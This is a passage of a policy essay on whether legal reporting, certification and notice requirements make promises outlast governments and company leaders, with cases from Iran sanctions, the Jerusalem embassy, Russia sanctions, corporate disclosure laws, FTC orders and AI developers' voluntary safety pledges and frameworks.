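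Current popularity might explain more, though the public isn't especially hostile to aid. British Foreign Policy Group polling, cited by Devpolicy Blog, put hostility at about 30%, and 53% of younger voters wanted to spend more than 0.3% of national income on aid. The larger difference may be in who complains. Most people who lose from aid cuts live abroad and can't vote in Britain, while climate policy has supporters at home who have spent money expecting it to continue, such as wind farm owners and electric car makers.

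The duty to have an adequate plan, which a court can enforce, best explains how ministers behaved when they wanted a way out. Under the climate acts, reporting an inadequate plan invites a lawsuit. That makes openly missing a target more awkward, so a government that no longer wants the target has more reason to ask Parliament to change the law. Still, the duty didn't stop Sunak from relaxing policies or the Scottish government from dropping its target. Under the aid act, ministers could easily break the promise and report it, so in the model of a successor's choices they never had to take on the burden of repeal, $R$. They had considered an amendment in 2020 and found that they could do without it.

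Three cases can't prove this explanation, particularly as no British government has yet missed a carbon budget, but the behaviour of politicians who oppose the climate target is consistent with it. In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the Climate Change Act without proposing a replacement. Reform UK, a right-wing populist party that was leading the polls at the time, promised to "ditch net-zero". Theresa May, the former Conservative prime minister who had strengthened the target, called Badenoch's plan a "retrograde step", as Carbon Brief reports.

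Parliament has continued to add commitments that a repeal would have to undo. In 2026 it approved the seventh carbon budget, which requires emissions in 2038–2042 to be about 87% below their 1990 level. In the Climate Change Committee's *Response to Parliament passing the Seventh Carbon Budget into law*, its chair, Nigel Topping, welcomed the certainty this would give businesses and investors. Investors may be less certain, because two parties have promised repeal. But a government that wants to escape the budget will have to put a bill through both Houses, which will give companies that have built factories by then time to object.

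## Agreements meant to outlast a president: when certification protects them and when it ends them

A foreign government that makes a deal with an American president knows that the next president may want to leave it. It can't sue the president or vote him out, as British campaigners and voters can with ministers over a bad climate plan. When talks on reviving the 2015 Iran nuclear deal began in 2021, three years after Donald Trump withdrew from it, Iran asked for a guarantee that no later president would do the same. Joe Biden's officials answered that no president could give one. In February 2022 Iran's foreign minister suggested to the Financial Times that Congress could at least declare its commitment to the deal, but Congress did not.

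A rough calculation shows how much this doubt reduces the concessions a president can get. Suppose relief from sanctions would be worth 10 a year to a country for ten years, or 100 in total. In return, the country must fill a reactor's core with cement at the start, which is hard to undo. It expects a new president after two years and sees an even chance that the sanctions will then return. The relief is worth 20 for the first two years and half of 80 for the rest, so the country will offer concessions worth at most 60. If a law raised the promise's chance of surviving to three-quarters, the relief would be worth 80, and the president negotiating the deal could ask for more. The same doubt reduces the value of any informal understanding, including whatever comes of the talks on AI that the United States and China announced in September 2026.

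Congress can't guarantee that a policy will last either, but it can decide what a later president has to sign and when. These requirements have made some promises harder to end and others easier.

### Iran: an endorsement every ninety days

Under the 2015 deal, Iran limited its nuclear programme and the United States and five other powers eased sanctions. Obama's officials described the deal as a nonbinding political commitment, so it needed no vote in Congress. Congress responded with the *Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act of 2015*, which required the president to send Congress any nuclear agreement with Iran within five days. He then had to wait thirty days, or sixty that summer, before easing any sanctions Congress had imposed.

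The president could ease those sanctions unless Congress enacted a resolution of disapproval. Senate Democrats blocked the resolution with a filibuster, according to Semafor's *Republicans and Democrats unite*, and the deadline passed on 17 September 2015 (Congressional Research Service, *Iran Nuclear Agreement*, 2015). The deal therefore went ahead although most members of Congress opposed it.

The act also required the president to decide, at least every 90 days, whether he could certify that Iran was fully carrying out the deal, that it had not committed a serious breach without putting it right, that it had done nothing that could significantly advance a nuclear weapons programme, and that the suspension of sanctions was proportionate to what Iran had done and "vital to the national security interests of the United States". International inspectors could supply evidence on Iran's conduct,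 but not on whether the bargain was good for America. As the Arms Control Association's *Trump Signals Iran Deal Showdown* pointed out, a president could therefore refuse to certify even if Iran was keeping every commitment.

A refusal to certify gave party leaders in Congress sixty days to introduce a bill restoring sanctions, in wording fixed by the act, but didn't itself restore any. The Congressional Research Service's *Options to Cease Implementing the Iran Nuclear Agreement* (2017) explains that the bill would get a quick vote without amendments and could pass the Senate by a simple majority. The same act required a much longer report on Iran every 180 days, but that report didn't trigger any procedure in Congress (Congressional Research Service, 2015).

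The sanctions relief depended on separate waivers. Congress's sanctions laws let presidents waive sanctions for only 120 days to six months at a time, and the sanctions came back if nobody renewed the waivers. The law firm Skadden (2017) considered these renewals "substantially more important" to the deal than the certifications.

Trump, who had campaigned against the deal, inherited both sets of deadlines. PBS reported that his secretary of state, Rex Tillerson, sent Congress the administration's first certification in April 2017, in a letter that also called Iran a leading sponsor of terrorism. In July, Tillerson and other cabinet members reportedly had to persuade Trump to certify again.

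By October Trump had had enough of reporting to Congress on the Iran deal every three months. Officials told the Associated Press that he hated this requirement most, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Trump looks for a way out of periodic review of Iran deal*. Inspectors kept finding that Iran was complying, so he couldn't easily claim otherwise. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff told senators that Iran was not in material breach, and the defence secretary, Jim Mattis, said that staying in the deal was in the national interest.

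Trump's aides hoped that refusing to certify might save the Iran nuclear deal. He would refuse once, they would assure Iran and the Europeans that the United States was staying in, and he would never have to face the question again. Tillerson said beforehand that Trump would ask Congress to amend the review act but wouldn't push lawmakers to restore sanctions, according to The Hill's *Trump to decertify Iran nuclear deal*.

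On 13 October 2017 Trump announced that he would not certify that the relief was proportionate. He added that he could cancel American participation "at any time" and told reporters that he preferred "a two-step process". Congress's sixty days to act ended on 12 December without legislation, according to *Trump Speech on Iran*, a transcript from the United States Institute of Peace. Republicans controlled both chambers and needed no Democratic votes to pass the bill.

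In January 2018 Trump renewed the waivers but warned that he would not renew them again unless European governments agreed to tougher terms. He withdrew from the agreement on 8 May, four days before the next renewal was due.

### Did the certification end the deal?

Trump could not ignore the deal because of the certification. Without it, he might have criticised Obama's agreement in speeches and left the details to officials, as presidents often do with policies they dislike. Instead he had to approve it officially in his first hundred days and again three months later. The American Conservative warned at the time that each deadline would give the deal's opponents another chance to lobby him. Because his supporters disliked the deal too, refusing benefited him politically, so the cost of exposure in the model of a successor's choices was negative.

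But Trump didn't need the certification to leave. The Congressional Research Service thought he could probably stop carrying out the deal without asking Congress, and he would have had to consider the waivers anyway. Tillerson and H.R. McMaster, the national security adviser, had both urged him to certify, but by May 2018 he had replaced them with opponents of the deal.

So the certification probably started the quarrel several months earlier, while the waivers set the date of the withdrawal. For two rounds the certification helped the deal a little, because Trump had no good evidence that Iran was cheating. The clause on proportionality removed that protection. If the drafters had limited the certification to Iran's conduct, he would have had to dispute the inspectors' findings or certify again.

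Many supporters of the review act wanted Congress to stop the deal but lacked the votes, so it's also a mistake to treat the act as a failed attempt to protect the deal. In that position, Congress often settles for requiring a report. Pray, in *Congressional Reporting Requirements*, quotes the former congressman Lee Hamilton calling such requirements "an easy out or a face-saving measure" for a member whose proposal can't pass.

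### Jerusalem: about 37 signatures in a row

For decades American presidents kept the embassy to Israel in Tel Aviv because they believed Israelis and Palestinians should negotiate the status of Jerusalem. Congress disagreed, and in 1995 it passed the Jerusalem Embassy Act, by 93 votes to 5 in the Senate. The act called for an embassy in Jerusalem by 31 May 1999. Until the embassy opened, the State Department could spend only half its yearly budget for buildings abroad.

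The act let the president suspend that penalty for six months at a time, if he told Congress beforehand that this was necessary to protect national security. A president who kept the embassy in Tel Aviv therefore had to sign a waiver twice a year to avoid the penalty. Bill Clinton, George W. Bush and Barack Obama signed every time. Bush had promised as a candidate to start moving the embassy as soon as he took office, and he added a sentence to his waivers saying that his administration was still committed to beginning the move.

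Trump made a similar promise and signed his first waiver in June 2017. On 6 December he recognised Jerusalem as Israel's capital and announced that the embassy would move there. He signed another waiver the same day because the embassy was still in Tel Aviv and the department would otherwise have lost the money. The embassy opened in Jerusalem in May 2018, and Biden left it there.

The old policy therefore survived about 37 deadlines and three changes of president before anyone ended it. If presidents decided at random, with a 95% chance of signing each time, a policy would have only a 15% chance of lasting that long:

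$$0.95^{37}\approx 0.15.$$

A president who accepts the case for a waiver in June will usually accept it in December, so frequent deadlines do little harm while the people signing agree with the policy. They become dangerous when a new president disagrees with it. A 90-day deadline then forces a decision within three months, possibly before the new president has appointed most of his officials, and allows up to sixteen chances to refuse in a single term.

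Refusal was also easier in the Iran case than in the Jerusalem case. Moving the embassy meant finding a building and risking violence in the region, and most presidents' own diplomats had told them it would damage peace talks. Refusing to certify the Iran deal took one speech and had no immediate legal effect.

### What Congress may no longer do

Congress once had a simpler way to hold presidents to a policy. It would delegate a power to the executive branch and let one chamber cancel any particular use of it. The Supreme Court ended this in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Jagdish Chadha had stayed in the United States after his student visa expired. Immigration officials suspended his deportation, and the House of Representatives reversed their decision under a law that let either chamber do so alone. The Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through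 both chambers and presenting it to the president to sign or veto. Justice Byron White, who dissented, counted nearly 200 laws with similar vetoes.

Report-and-wait rules survived the Court's ruling against the one-house veto. The Court contrasted that veto with an older arrangement in which new rules for the federal courts went to Congress before taking effect, so that Congress had time to pass a law against them. The delay under a report-and-wait rule comes from the original statute, which both chambers passed and a president signed, so Congress doesn't need another vote to make a president wait.

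Stopping him is much harder. Once the wait is over, the action can go ahead unless Congress has enacted a law against it. The president who proposed the action can veto that bill, and overriding him takes two-thirds of both chambers. In August 2026, for example, the Trump administration sent Congress an agreement to share civilian nuclear technology with Saudi Arabia, due to take effect after a review of about three months. Democrats introduced a resolution to block it, but The Pulse of NH's *Democrats propose bill to strike down controversial Saudi nuclear deal* judged the resolution's chances very poor because of the likely veto. Senators from both parties also complained that the administration had classified two side letters to the agreement, so the public couldn't read everything under review.

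Congressional votes that bypass the president have political force at most. In June 2026 both chambers passed a resolution directing Trump to withdraw American forces from the war with Iran (Zengerle, 2026, *Trump sends Congress formal notice that Iran conflict has resumed*). The administration didn't carry it out and argued that it was not legally binding (Mediafax, *Senatul SUA blochează încercarea de a opri războiul lui Trump cu Iranul*), presumably because the resolution had never gone to Trump for signature.

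### Russia: a month's notice

In 2017 many members of Congress suspected that Trump would lift the sanctions Obama had imposed on Russia for seizing Crimea and interfering in the 2016 election. Former officials told Yahoo News that, within weeks of taking office, the new administration had asked the State Department for ways to ease them. Congress passed the Countering America's Adversaries Through Sanctions Act that summer, by 419 votes to 3 in the House and 98 to 2 in the Senate.

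Section 216 of the act reversed the arrangement used for Iran. The sanctions stay in force without the president having to sign anything at regular intervals. To end them, waive them for a particular person, or license a transaction that would significantly change American policy towards Russia, he must send Congress a report explaining why, then wait thirty days, or sixty if he reports in the summer.

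The act also extends the wait by twelve days if both chambers pass a resolution of disapproval, and by ten more if the president vetoes it. Trump signed the bill but objected that, under *Chadha*, Congress couldn't lengthen the wait with a resolution that hadn't become law. He nevertheless said he expected to respect the longer waits. The Iran review act contains the same extensions.

Congress had a chance to keep sanctions in place in December 2018, when the Treasury gave notice that it would lift them on the aluminium company Rusal and two related firms because the Russian businessman Oleg Deripaska had agreed to reduce his stakes in them. The House voted 362 to 53 for a resolution to keep the sanctions. In the Senate, 57 members voted to proceed with the resolution, three short of the sixty needed, and 42 voted against. The Treasury lifted the sanctions on 27 January 2019.

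Clear majorities in both chambers opposed the decision but couldn't prevent it. The notice still had some value, because the Treasury had to publish and defend the terms before the sanctions ended. The rule may also have discouraged Trump from attempting something larger, such as ending the Crimea sanctions altogether, though nobody can observe an attempt he decided not to make. The near-unanimous vote on the act would have discouraged him even without section 216.

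Biden inherited the rule in 2021, but after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 he was adding sanctions rather than lifting them. He imposed most of them under a new executive order that section 216 doesn't cover, so a successor could revoke them without notifying Congress. In January 2025, five days before Trump returned to office, Biden's Treasury sanctioned nearly a hundred Russian banks and companies a second time under one of the older orders, which section 216 does cover. Without a new law, this made his policy slightly harder to reverse, because Trump would now have to report to Congress and wait before releasing those banks and companies completely.

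### Nuclear modernization: a promise both parties wanted

Obama needed two-thirds of the Senate to approve New START, a 2010 treaty that limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each. Republican senators wanted an assurance that he would replace the ageing weapons that remained. A defence law already required him to send the Senate, with the treaty, a ten-year plan and budget for the warheads, laboratories, missiles, submarines and bombers. During negotiations with the senators, he added several billion dollars to the plan, and the Senate approved the treaty by 71 votes to 26.

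The Senate attached a condition to its approval that applied to Obama and any later president. If Congress voted less money than the plan required, or the work needed more than expected, the president had to report within sixty days how he proposed to make up the difference and whether remaining in the treaty was still in the national interest. A separate law required a yearly report with ten-year cost estimates, starting with the 2013 budget.

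The plan first slipped under Obama, the president who had made it. His February 2012 budget postponed a new plutonium laboratory at Los Alamos by at least five years, and Republicans accused him of breaking the bargain. But the larger programme survived three changes of president. Trump kept it in 2018 and added two weapons. Biden kept nearly all of it, and when he tried to cancel one of Trump's additions, a cruise missile launched from ships or submarines, Congress continued to fund it. The Congressional Budget Office estimated the ten-year cost of nuclear forces at $355 billion in 2013 and $946 billion in 2025, without adjusting for inflation.

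The reports did little to sustain the funding. Leaders of both parties supported modernization, the existing submarines and missiles were wearing out, and the work brought jobs to many states. Neither party's leaders have moved to abandon the programme since New START expired in February 2026, though support should have weakened then if it had depended on fear of having to justify the treaty. The plan probably mattered most in 2010, when it gave hesitant Republicans a reason to vote for the treaty.

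### Who has to act

These laws differ most in what happens when nobody does anything.

| Policy | What the law requires | Who must act to end the policy | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran deal, certification | The president certifies every 90 days | Congress, by passing a law | Sanctions relief continues, but Congress gets a fast vote |
| Iran deal, waivers | The administration renews them every 120 days to six months | Nobody | Sanctions return |
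| Embassy in Tel Aviv | The president signs a waiver every six months | Nobody | The State Department loses half its buildings budget |
| Russia sanctions | The president reports and waits 30 or 60 days before easing them | The president | Sanctions stay |
| Nuclear modernization | The president reports within 60 days of a shortfall | Congress, by cutting the money | Spending depends on each year's budget |

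If a promise needs repeated approval, any one person who has to approve it can end it by refusing. If the law instead requires a successor to give notice before ending a policy, a lukewarm president can leave the policy alone and let officials carry on. A hostile president can still end it, but has to begin the process openly and face a few weeks of argument.

Congress could have protected the Iran deal in this second way, by requiring thirty days' notice before a president restored the sanctions. Trump's announcement in May 2018 would then have started a month of hearings, during which European governments and American generals could have made their case. That might have won better terms for companies already trading with Iran, but it probably wouldn't have saved the deal. Opponents of lifting the sanctions on Rusal failed to stop it, even though they had far more support in Congress than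 the Iran deal ever did.

Choosing the default also means choosing whose promise to protect. The Russia rule makes it harder to ease sanctions, so it strengthens an American threat to keep them until Russia changes its behaviour. But it weakens any promise to lift them afterwards, because Russia can expect Congress to interfere. The Iran waivers had a similar drawback. Long before the 2016 election was decided, companies considering investments that would take ten years to pay off knew that the relief could end within months.

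A recent law on Taiwan is much weaker than any of these. The United States has no diplomatic relations with Taiwan, and the State Department limits how its officials may meet their Taiwanese counterparts. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo abolished these limits in January 2021, in the last days of Trump's first term, and Biden's State Department issued new ones that April. The Taiwan Assurance Implementation Act, which Trump signed in December 2025, requires the department to review its guidelines at least every five years and tell Congress about any opportunities and plans to lift the remaining restrictions.

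The department doesn't have to lift any of them, and its answer doesn't trigger any procedure in Congress. Five years is also longer than a presidential term, so an administration could tighten the rules and leave office before the next review was due. The law makes the department revisit the subject regularly and gives Taiwan's supporters in Congress something to ask about. It doesn't force a later administration to choose publicly between keeping the existing policy and ending it, so Taiwan avoids the kind of confrontation that arose over the Iran deal every 90 days.

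### When the president decides whether the clock has started

The Iran review act also applied to later agreements, and in 2026 Trump was the one who wanted to ease sanctions. The United States and Israel had begun attacking Iran on 28 February. On 17 June Trump formally signed a memorandum with Iran to end the fighting, open the Strait of Hormuz to shipping and begin sixty days of talks on Iran's nuclear programme. It committed the United States to waive sanctions on Iranian oil "immediately", although the review act forbids easing statutory sanctions under a nuclear agreement until Congress has had thirty days to review it.

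Secretary of State Marco Rubio, a leading supporter of the act as a senator, had told a House committee on 3 June that the administration would comply once it reached a deal, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *اتفاق إيران في مرمى «الكونغرس»* reports. But several Republican senators now said that Congress didn't need to review the memorandum because it was only a framework for further talks. The Democratic senator Tim Kaine, who helped write the act, thought the need for review depended on whether the text contained any nuclear commitments, according to Jewish Insider's *Some senators say Iran deal can skip Congress — for now* (2026).

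A Justice Department memo left Vice President JD Vance "quite confident" that Trump could temporarily lift the oil sanctions without Congress. Semafor's *Can the US waive sanctions on Iranian oil?* reports that the Harvard law professor Jack Goldsmith thought the administration probably lacked that power, but he also thought a lawsuit would likely fail because few people would have the right to bring one. The Free Press' *The Iran Deal Trump Can't Legally Make* also argues that the waivers were unlawful and doubts that any institution would make Trump comply.

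Bridgeman (2026) argued in *Time to Repeal INARA and Move Forward with the Iran MoU* that Congress should repeal the act, because keeping it would mean either prolonging a disastrous war or ignoring the law. The act's waiting period had seemed a modest check on Obama, but during a war it could delay a ceasefire that depended on immediate sanctions relief.

The memorandum soon broke down. In July Trump told Congress that Iran had violated it by attacking commercial ships and that he had ordered new strikes, Zengerle reports.

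Trump had already avoided a stricter deadline during the same war. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires a president to report to Congress within 48 hours of starting hostilities and to end them within sixty days unless Congress approves, so the policy is supposed to stop if Congress does nothing. The sixty days ran out on 1 May. Trump declared that an April ceasefire had ended the hostilities, although attacks continued and American ships were still blockading Iranian ports.

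The Iran review act depends on whether there is a nuclear agreement, and the War Powers Resolution on whether there are hostilities. In both cases the president decided first, and nobody could readily overrule him. Drafters could reduce this problem by tying a deadline to something outsiders can observe, such as the publication of a sanctions waiver, but they would also need to give somebody the right to enforce the deadline. Under the review act, documents go only to congressional committees and leaders, so a publisher would struggle to sue as Lawfare did over missing agreements.

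## Do companies keep promises when management changes?

A company remains the same legal person when its chief executive changes, so the new managers inherit its debts, contracts and reporting duties, much as a new government inherits a country's treaties. But the company's own policies aren't law, and the new managers can rewrite them immediately without asking anyone outside the company.

A published policy has some legal force. American regulators can punish a company for misleading its customers, and investors can sue over false statements. But a company that announces a change of policy before acting on it hasn't deceived anyone.

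A sale can also transfer a business without transferring the promise. The table shows the usual position in the United States, though contracts and particular statutes can change it.

| What happens | Legal duties | Voluntary policy |
|---|---|---|
| New chief executive or board | Stay with the company | The new managers can rewrite it |
| A buyer takes all the shares | Stay with the company | The new owner can have it rewritten |
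| Two companies merge | Pass to the company that survives | The survivor chooses what to keep |
| A buyer takes only selected assets | Mostly stay with the seller | Stays with the seller, which may have no business left |
| A rival hires the staff and licenses the technology | Stay with the old company | The staff now follow the rival's policy |

The case in the last row happened to Inflection AI, one of the first seven companies to give the White House safety pledges in 2023. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Inflection's chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, and most of its staff, and reportedly paid about $650 million, mainly to license its models. Although Microsoft hadn't bought the company, Britain's competition authority treated the deal as a merger, and allowed it. The promises were still Inflection's, but most of the people who could have kept them now worked elsewhere. Microsoft had given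 the same pledges, so perhaps little was lost. But a company that had promised nothing could have acquired the same people and technology in the same way.

### Figures that were already public

In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded partly through that year's Dodd-Frank Act, a law mostly about banks. Mine owners that file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, must now use those reports to disclose their safety violations, the resulting legal actions and any deaths, as the SEC's *Mine Safety Disclosure* (2011) explains. American companies must also announce within four business days any order from an inspector who finds miners in imminent danger.

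The government already published these safety records on a website that few people visited, so the new rule was a good test of whether it matters where information appears. Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2016), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports*, compared mines owned by the 151 companies under the rule with mines whose owners don't file with the SEC. After the rule took effect, safety citations per hour of inspection fell by 11% and injuries by 13% at the covered companies' mines relative to the other mines.

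The two groups had followed similar trends since 2000, and they reacted alike to a 2006 safety law that followed earlier disasters and applied to every mine. This is evidence against the possibility that public anger after the disaster would have produced the same result without the rule. The improvement came with lower output per hour of work at coal mines, which added labour costs of about 0.9% of revenue. The version published in 2017, summarised in Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, reports effects in the same directions.

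Much of the pressure seems to have come from investors. Christensen and colleagues found that a company's shares fell by 0.41% on average when it announced an imminent-danger order. Mutual funds also reduced their holdings, and funds that advertise socially responsible investment reduced theirs the most. A new chief executive faces the same pressure from investors as the old one did, whatever either had promised.

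Since 2013 Britain has required companies listed on major stock exchanges to state their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. A European register already held yearly figures for individual power stations and factories, but readers had to work out who owned each one. In *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance*, Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues (2021) traced the sites to their owners and found that companies under the British rule cut emissions by about 8% relative to a control group of European firms. The companies' gross margins didn't change significantly.

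The size of that effect is less certain than its direction. In a working paper a year earlier, Downar and colleagues (2020) put the cut at 14–18%. They also found larger cuts at companies followed by more financial analysts, which again suggests that reports work better when people read them.

Both studies used figures that someone other than the company had checked. Government inspectors write the mine citations, and the European emissions register holds verified data. The Toxics Release Inventory, an American programme dating from 1986, relies much more on what companies report about themselves. Factories, mines and power plants estimate how much of each listed chemical they release, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the results. Releases fell by 21% between 2014 and 2023, according to the EPA's *New Data Shows Chemical Releases Decline While American Economy Thrives*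 (2025).

That decline is poor evidence that reporting reduces releases. Every covered site must report, so the national total has no comparison group, and the EPA's *Trends in Releases* page lists other influences such as production levels, raw materials and pollution controls. Releases also fell by 21% in the slightly earlier decade from 2013 to 2022, and the largest contribution came from metal mines putting less waste on land.

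Some of the reported improvement may not have happened at all. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared companies' reports of air pollution with readings from the EPA's own monitors, and found that large reported drops didn't always show up in the air. They also checked the first digits of the numbers. In many naturally varying sets of figures, the digit $d$ comes first with a frequency of

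$$\log_{10}\left(1+\frac{1}{d}\right),$$

so about 30% of the figures begin with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9. People who invent or round numbers seldom reproduce this pattern. The companies' figures for lead and nitric acid didn't fit it, which led De Marchi and Hamilton to suspect that plants were reporting those two inaccurately.

The government can add its own errors to the data. In 2019 the EPA's inspector general found that the public data on hazardous releases from sewage treatment works was wrong, and issued an alert before finishing the audit, according to infoDOCKET's *EPA's Inspector General Issues Management Alert* (2019).

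### Targets that disappeared

A company can publish accurate emissions figures every year without ever mentioning that it once promised to cut its emissions. Finland's national airline, Finnair, had a climate target for 2020. When 2020 came, its financial statements didn't mention that target and gave two new ones, for 2025 and 2045, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025).

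Finnair was one of many such companies. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) tracks 1,041 firms whose voluntary targets ended in 2020. It uses the largest international collection of companies' climate disclosures, and counts only targets that had run for more than three years and covered most of a firm's own emissions or those from its purchased energy. By 2021, 633 firms had met their targets and 88 had failed. The other 320, or 31%, had stopped reporting on the target without disclosing how it ended.

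Some of the 320 firms had replaced their target with a more ambitious one. But where the target was an absolute amount, the researchers could calculate the result from the firms' own emissions disclosures, and 63% of those firms would have missed it. The pandemic is a poor explanation, since only 15% of the targets disappeared in 2020.

Firms that openly missed their targets suffered very little for it. Jiang and colleagues found that their share prices didn't fall significantly, shareholders didn't submit more environmental proposals and press coverage didn't become more negative. Environmental ratings didn't fall significantly either, except that one agency marked down firms that had missed easy targets. Yet press coverage and ratings had both improved when firms announced the targets. The press reported only three of the 88 failures, and all three firms had admitted them in their own reports.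 Shares in two of the three, FedEx and Kraft Heinz, lost roughly 4% and 6% relative to the market around the time of the articles, and both firms received environmental proposals from shareholders the following year. Two firms are too few to prove much, but they suggest that investors may penalise firms more for admitting a failure than for staying silent about it.

Firms' targets disappeared more often in countries that required environmental disclosure (34%) than elsewhere (22%), which looks bad for reporting laws. The researchers suggest that closer scrutiny makes an open failure more damaging, so firms drop the target instead. Alternatively, firms elsewhere may have exaggerated their success more often. Countries also differ in many other ways, so this comparison is much weaker evidence than the British and American experiments with a control group. Still, these laws usually require a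 firm to report its current emissions but not to account for an old target.

In the model of a successor's choices, the firms had found a way out that the model left out. A company's managers can't repeal the reporting law, so $R$ drops out, but they can rewrite the promise and report truthfully on the new one. Let $C$ be what they expect to lose by rewriting it. The old promise then holds only if

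$$B<\min\{\,p_1A,\;\; W+p_2A,\;\; C\,\}.$$

In the earlier example, $A=15$ and $B=10$. Suppose there is a 40% chance that people notice the rewrite, and that it would anger them half as much as an open breach. Then $C=0.4\times7.5=3$, and the managers rewrite. They could have done this just as easily before the law existed, so the law has added nothing. A duty to publish the old wording beside the new, with reasons, would raise $C$. California now requires large AI developers to publish and justify material changes to their safety policies.

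### What Elon Musk couldn't rewrite

An American company accused of misleading its customers often settles with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, by agreeing to a consent order, which commonly lasts twenty years. The order typically names the company's "successors and assigns", so a merger or a new owner doesn't end the obligation, and it requires the company to tell the agency about major changes in its structure. Each violation can bring a penalty of more than $50,000, and one careless practice may count as millions of violations.

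Twitter accepted such an order in 2011 after hackers got into its accounts. In May 2022 it paid $150 million for breaking the order by targeting advertising with phone numbers and email addresses that people had given for security. A new order required a stronger privacy programme and regular outside assessments. Twitter's old managers had therefore broken a binding promise before Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022.

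Musk quickly abandoned several voluntary commitments. In November Twitter stopped enforcing its rule against false claims about Covid-19, and the following May it left the European Union's voluntary code on disinformation. But when the company, by then called X, asked a federal court in July 2023 to end or change the order, a judge refused.

The order also seems to have affected decisions inside the company. In December 2022 Musk told staff to give outside writers full access to the company's systems. According to a letter that the FTC's chair, Lina Khan, sent to Congress in 2024, longtime security employees feared that this would break the order and arranged more limited access. This is the FTC's own account, and Republicans in the House accused the agency of harassing Musk. But it describes the same new owner treating two kinds of promise very differently within months, which is about as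 close as we can get to a test of how a change of owner affects a company's promises.

It took an agency willing to investigate, though, and a new administration's commissioners could agree to end an order early.

Since 2002, US law has required the chief executive and finance chief of every company listed in the United States to certify its quarterly and annual reports. An executive who wilfully certifies a false report faces up to twenty years in prison. Facebook's 2019 settlement with the FTC, which included a $5 billion penalty, similarly required Mark Zuckerberg to certify every quarter that the company had the required privacy programme, a duty that will pass to his successor.

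Requiring a personal signature partly solves the problem of inherited promises, because a new chief executive must make the statement in their own name within a few months of arriving. The requirement works best for facts that the signer can check. An executive could easily sign a declaration that the company "takes safety seriously", whatever the company had done that year.

### A report that only shareholders need to see

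Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading AI developers, are both Delaware public benefit corporations. Directors of such a company must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of other people the company affects and a public benefit named in its charter. At least every two years, the company must send its shareholders a statement on how it has promoted that benefit, including the standards the board chose and the board's assessment of whether the company met them.

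The duty survives a change of chief executive, but outsiders have little power to check or enforce it. Unless the charter provides otherwise, the company doesn't have to publish the statement or let an independent body check it. Only shareholders with a substantial stake can sue over how directors balance competing interests. That stake is generally 2% of the shares, or $2 million worth in a listed company if that is less. A buyer who acquires every share would be the only person entitled to receive the statement or complain about it.

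A majority of shareholders can also vote to give up benefit corporation status. Elon Musk's xAI began in 2023 as a benefit corporation in Nevada and had dropped the status by May 2024, under the same owner and without announcing it.

OpenAI's promises to state officials may bind it more tightly. In 2025, to get the attorneys general of Delaware and California to accept its restructuring, it agreed to give power over safety to a committee of the non-profit foundation that controls it. The committee can require safeguards, including halting a model's release. A later chief executive can't cancel this agreement alone, and officials outside the company know what it promised.

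### Sixteen companies and their pledges

In 2023 fifteen AI companies gave the White House voluntary pledges on safety, security and public trust, and Apple joined them in 2024. Nobody had to report whether the companies kept their pledges. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to determine this from what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They divided the eight pledges into 30 yes-or-no questions. Two researchers answered each question for each company, and the whole team settled disagreements, which arose in about a quarter of cases.

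The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13%. The worst results concerned protecting model weights, the files of numbers that a thief would need in order to copy a model. Eleven companies had published nothing that earned a point, and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives a figure of 22.9%, but the individual scores it describes fit the lower one.)

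A company with a low score may still have kept its word, because only one of the eight pledges was about publishing information, and a company has good reason not to describe its defences against theft in detail. High scores can also mislead. Companies scored highest, averaging 92%, on marking AI-generated pictures and sound, but half of them got full marks because they didn't make models that generate either.

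Wang and colleagues doubted that some of the wording could mean much because it was so loose. For example, the companies had promised "generally" to empower their safety teams and protect children. The team recommended that companies report, perhaps six months after making a pledge, what they had done about it and what they had changed as a result. Even a perfect score can't show that a pledge changed anything unless we know what the company did before, since it may have promised only what it was already doing.

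### The same leaders, a different promise

The most important voluntary promises in AI are in the developers' safety frameworks, their written policies on dangerous capabilities. Pistillo (2025) describes their basic design in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*. A company decides in advance which abilities would make a model too dangerous without further protection, such as real help in making a biological weapon. The company promises to add safeguards if a model reaches that point, and to stop development and release if the safeguards aren't good enough. Pistillo also collects the common criticisms that the thresholds are vague, that outsiders can't check them, and that the policies don't set out clearly how companies will update them.

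Rost (2026) compared six arrangements in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* and judged the developers' voluntary commitments to have the weakest institutional design, though they cover the most capable systems in existence. He acknowledges that his ratings are one analyst's judgment.

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, it committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models". On 24 February 2026 the company replaced the policy with a version that dropped this commitment. Under the new version, Anthropic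 would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that Anthropic told Business Insider it was responding to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive argued that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", and a board member defended a more flexible approach than "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The phrase alludes to Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast because he knew he would want to steer towards the sirens once he heard them.

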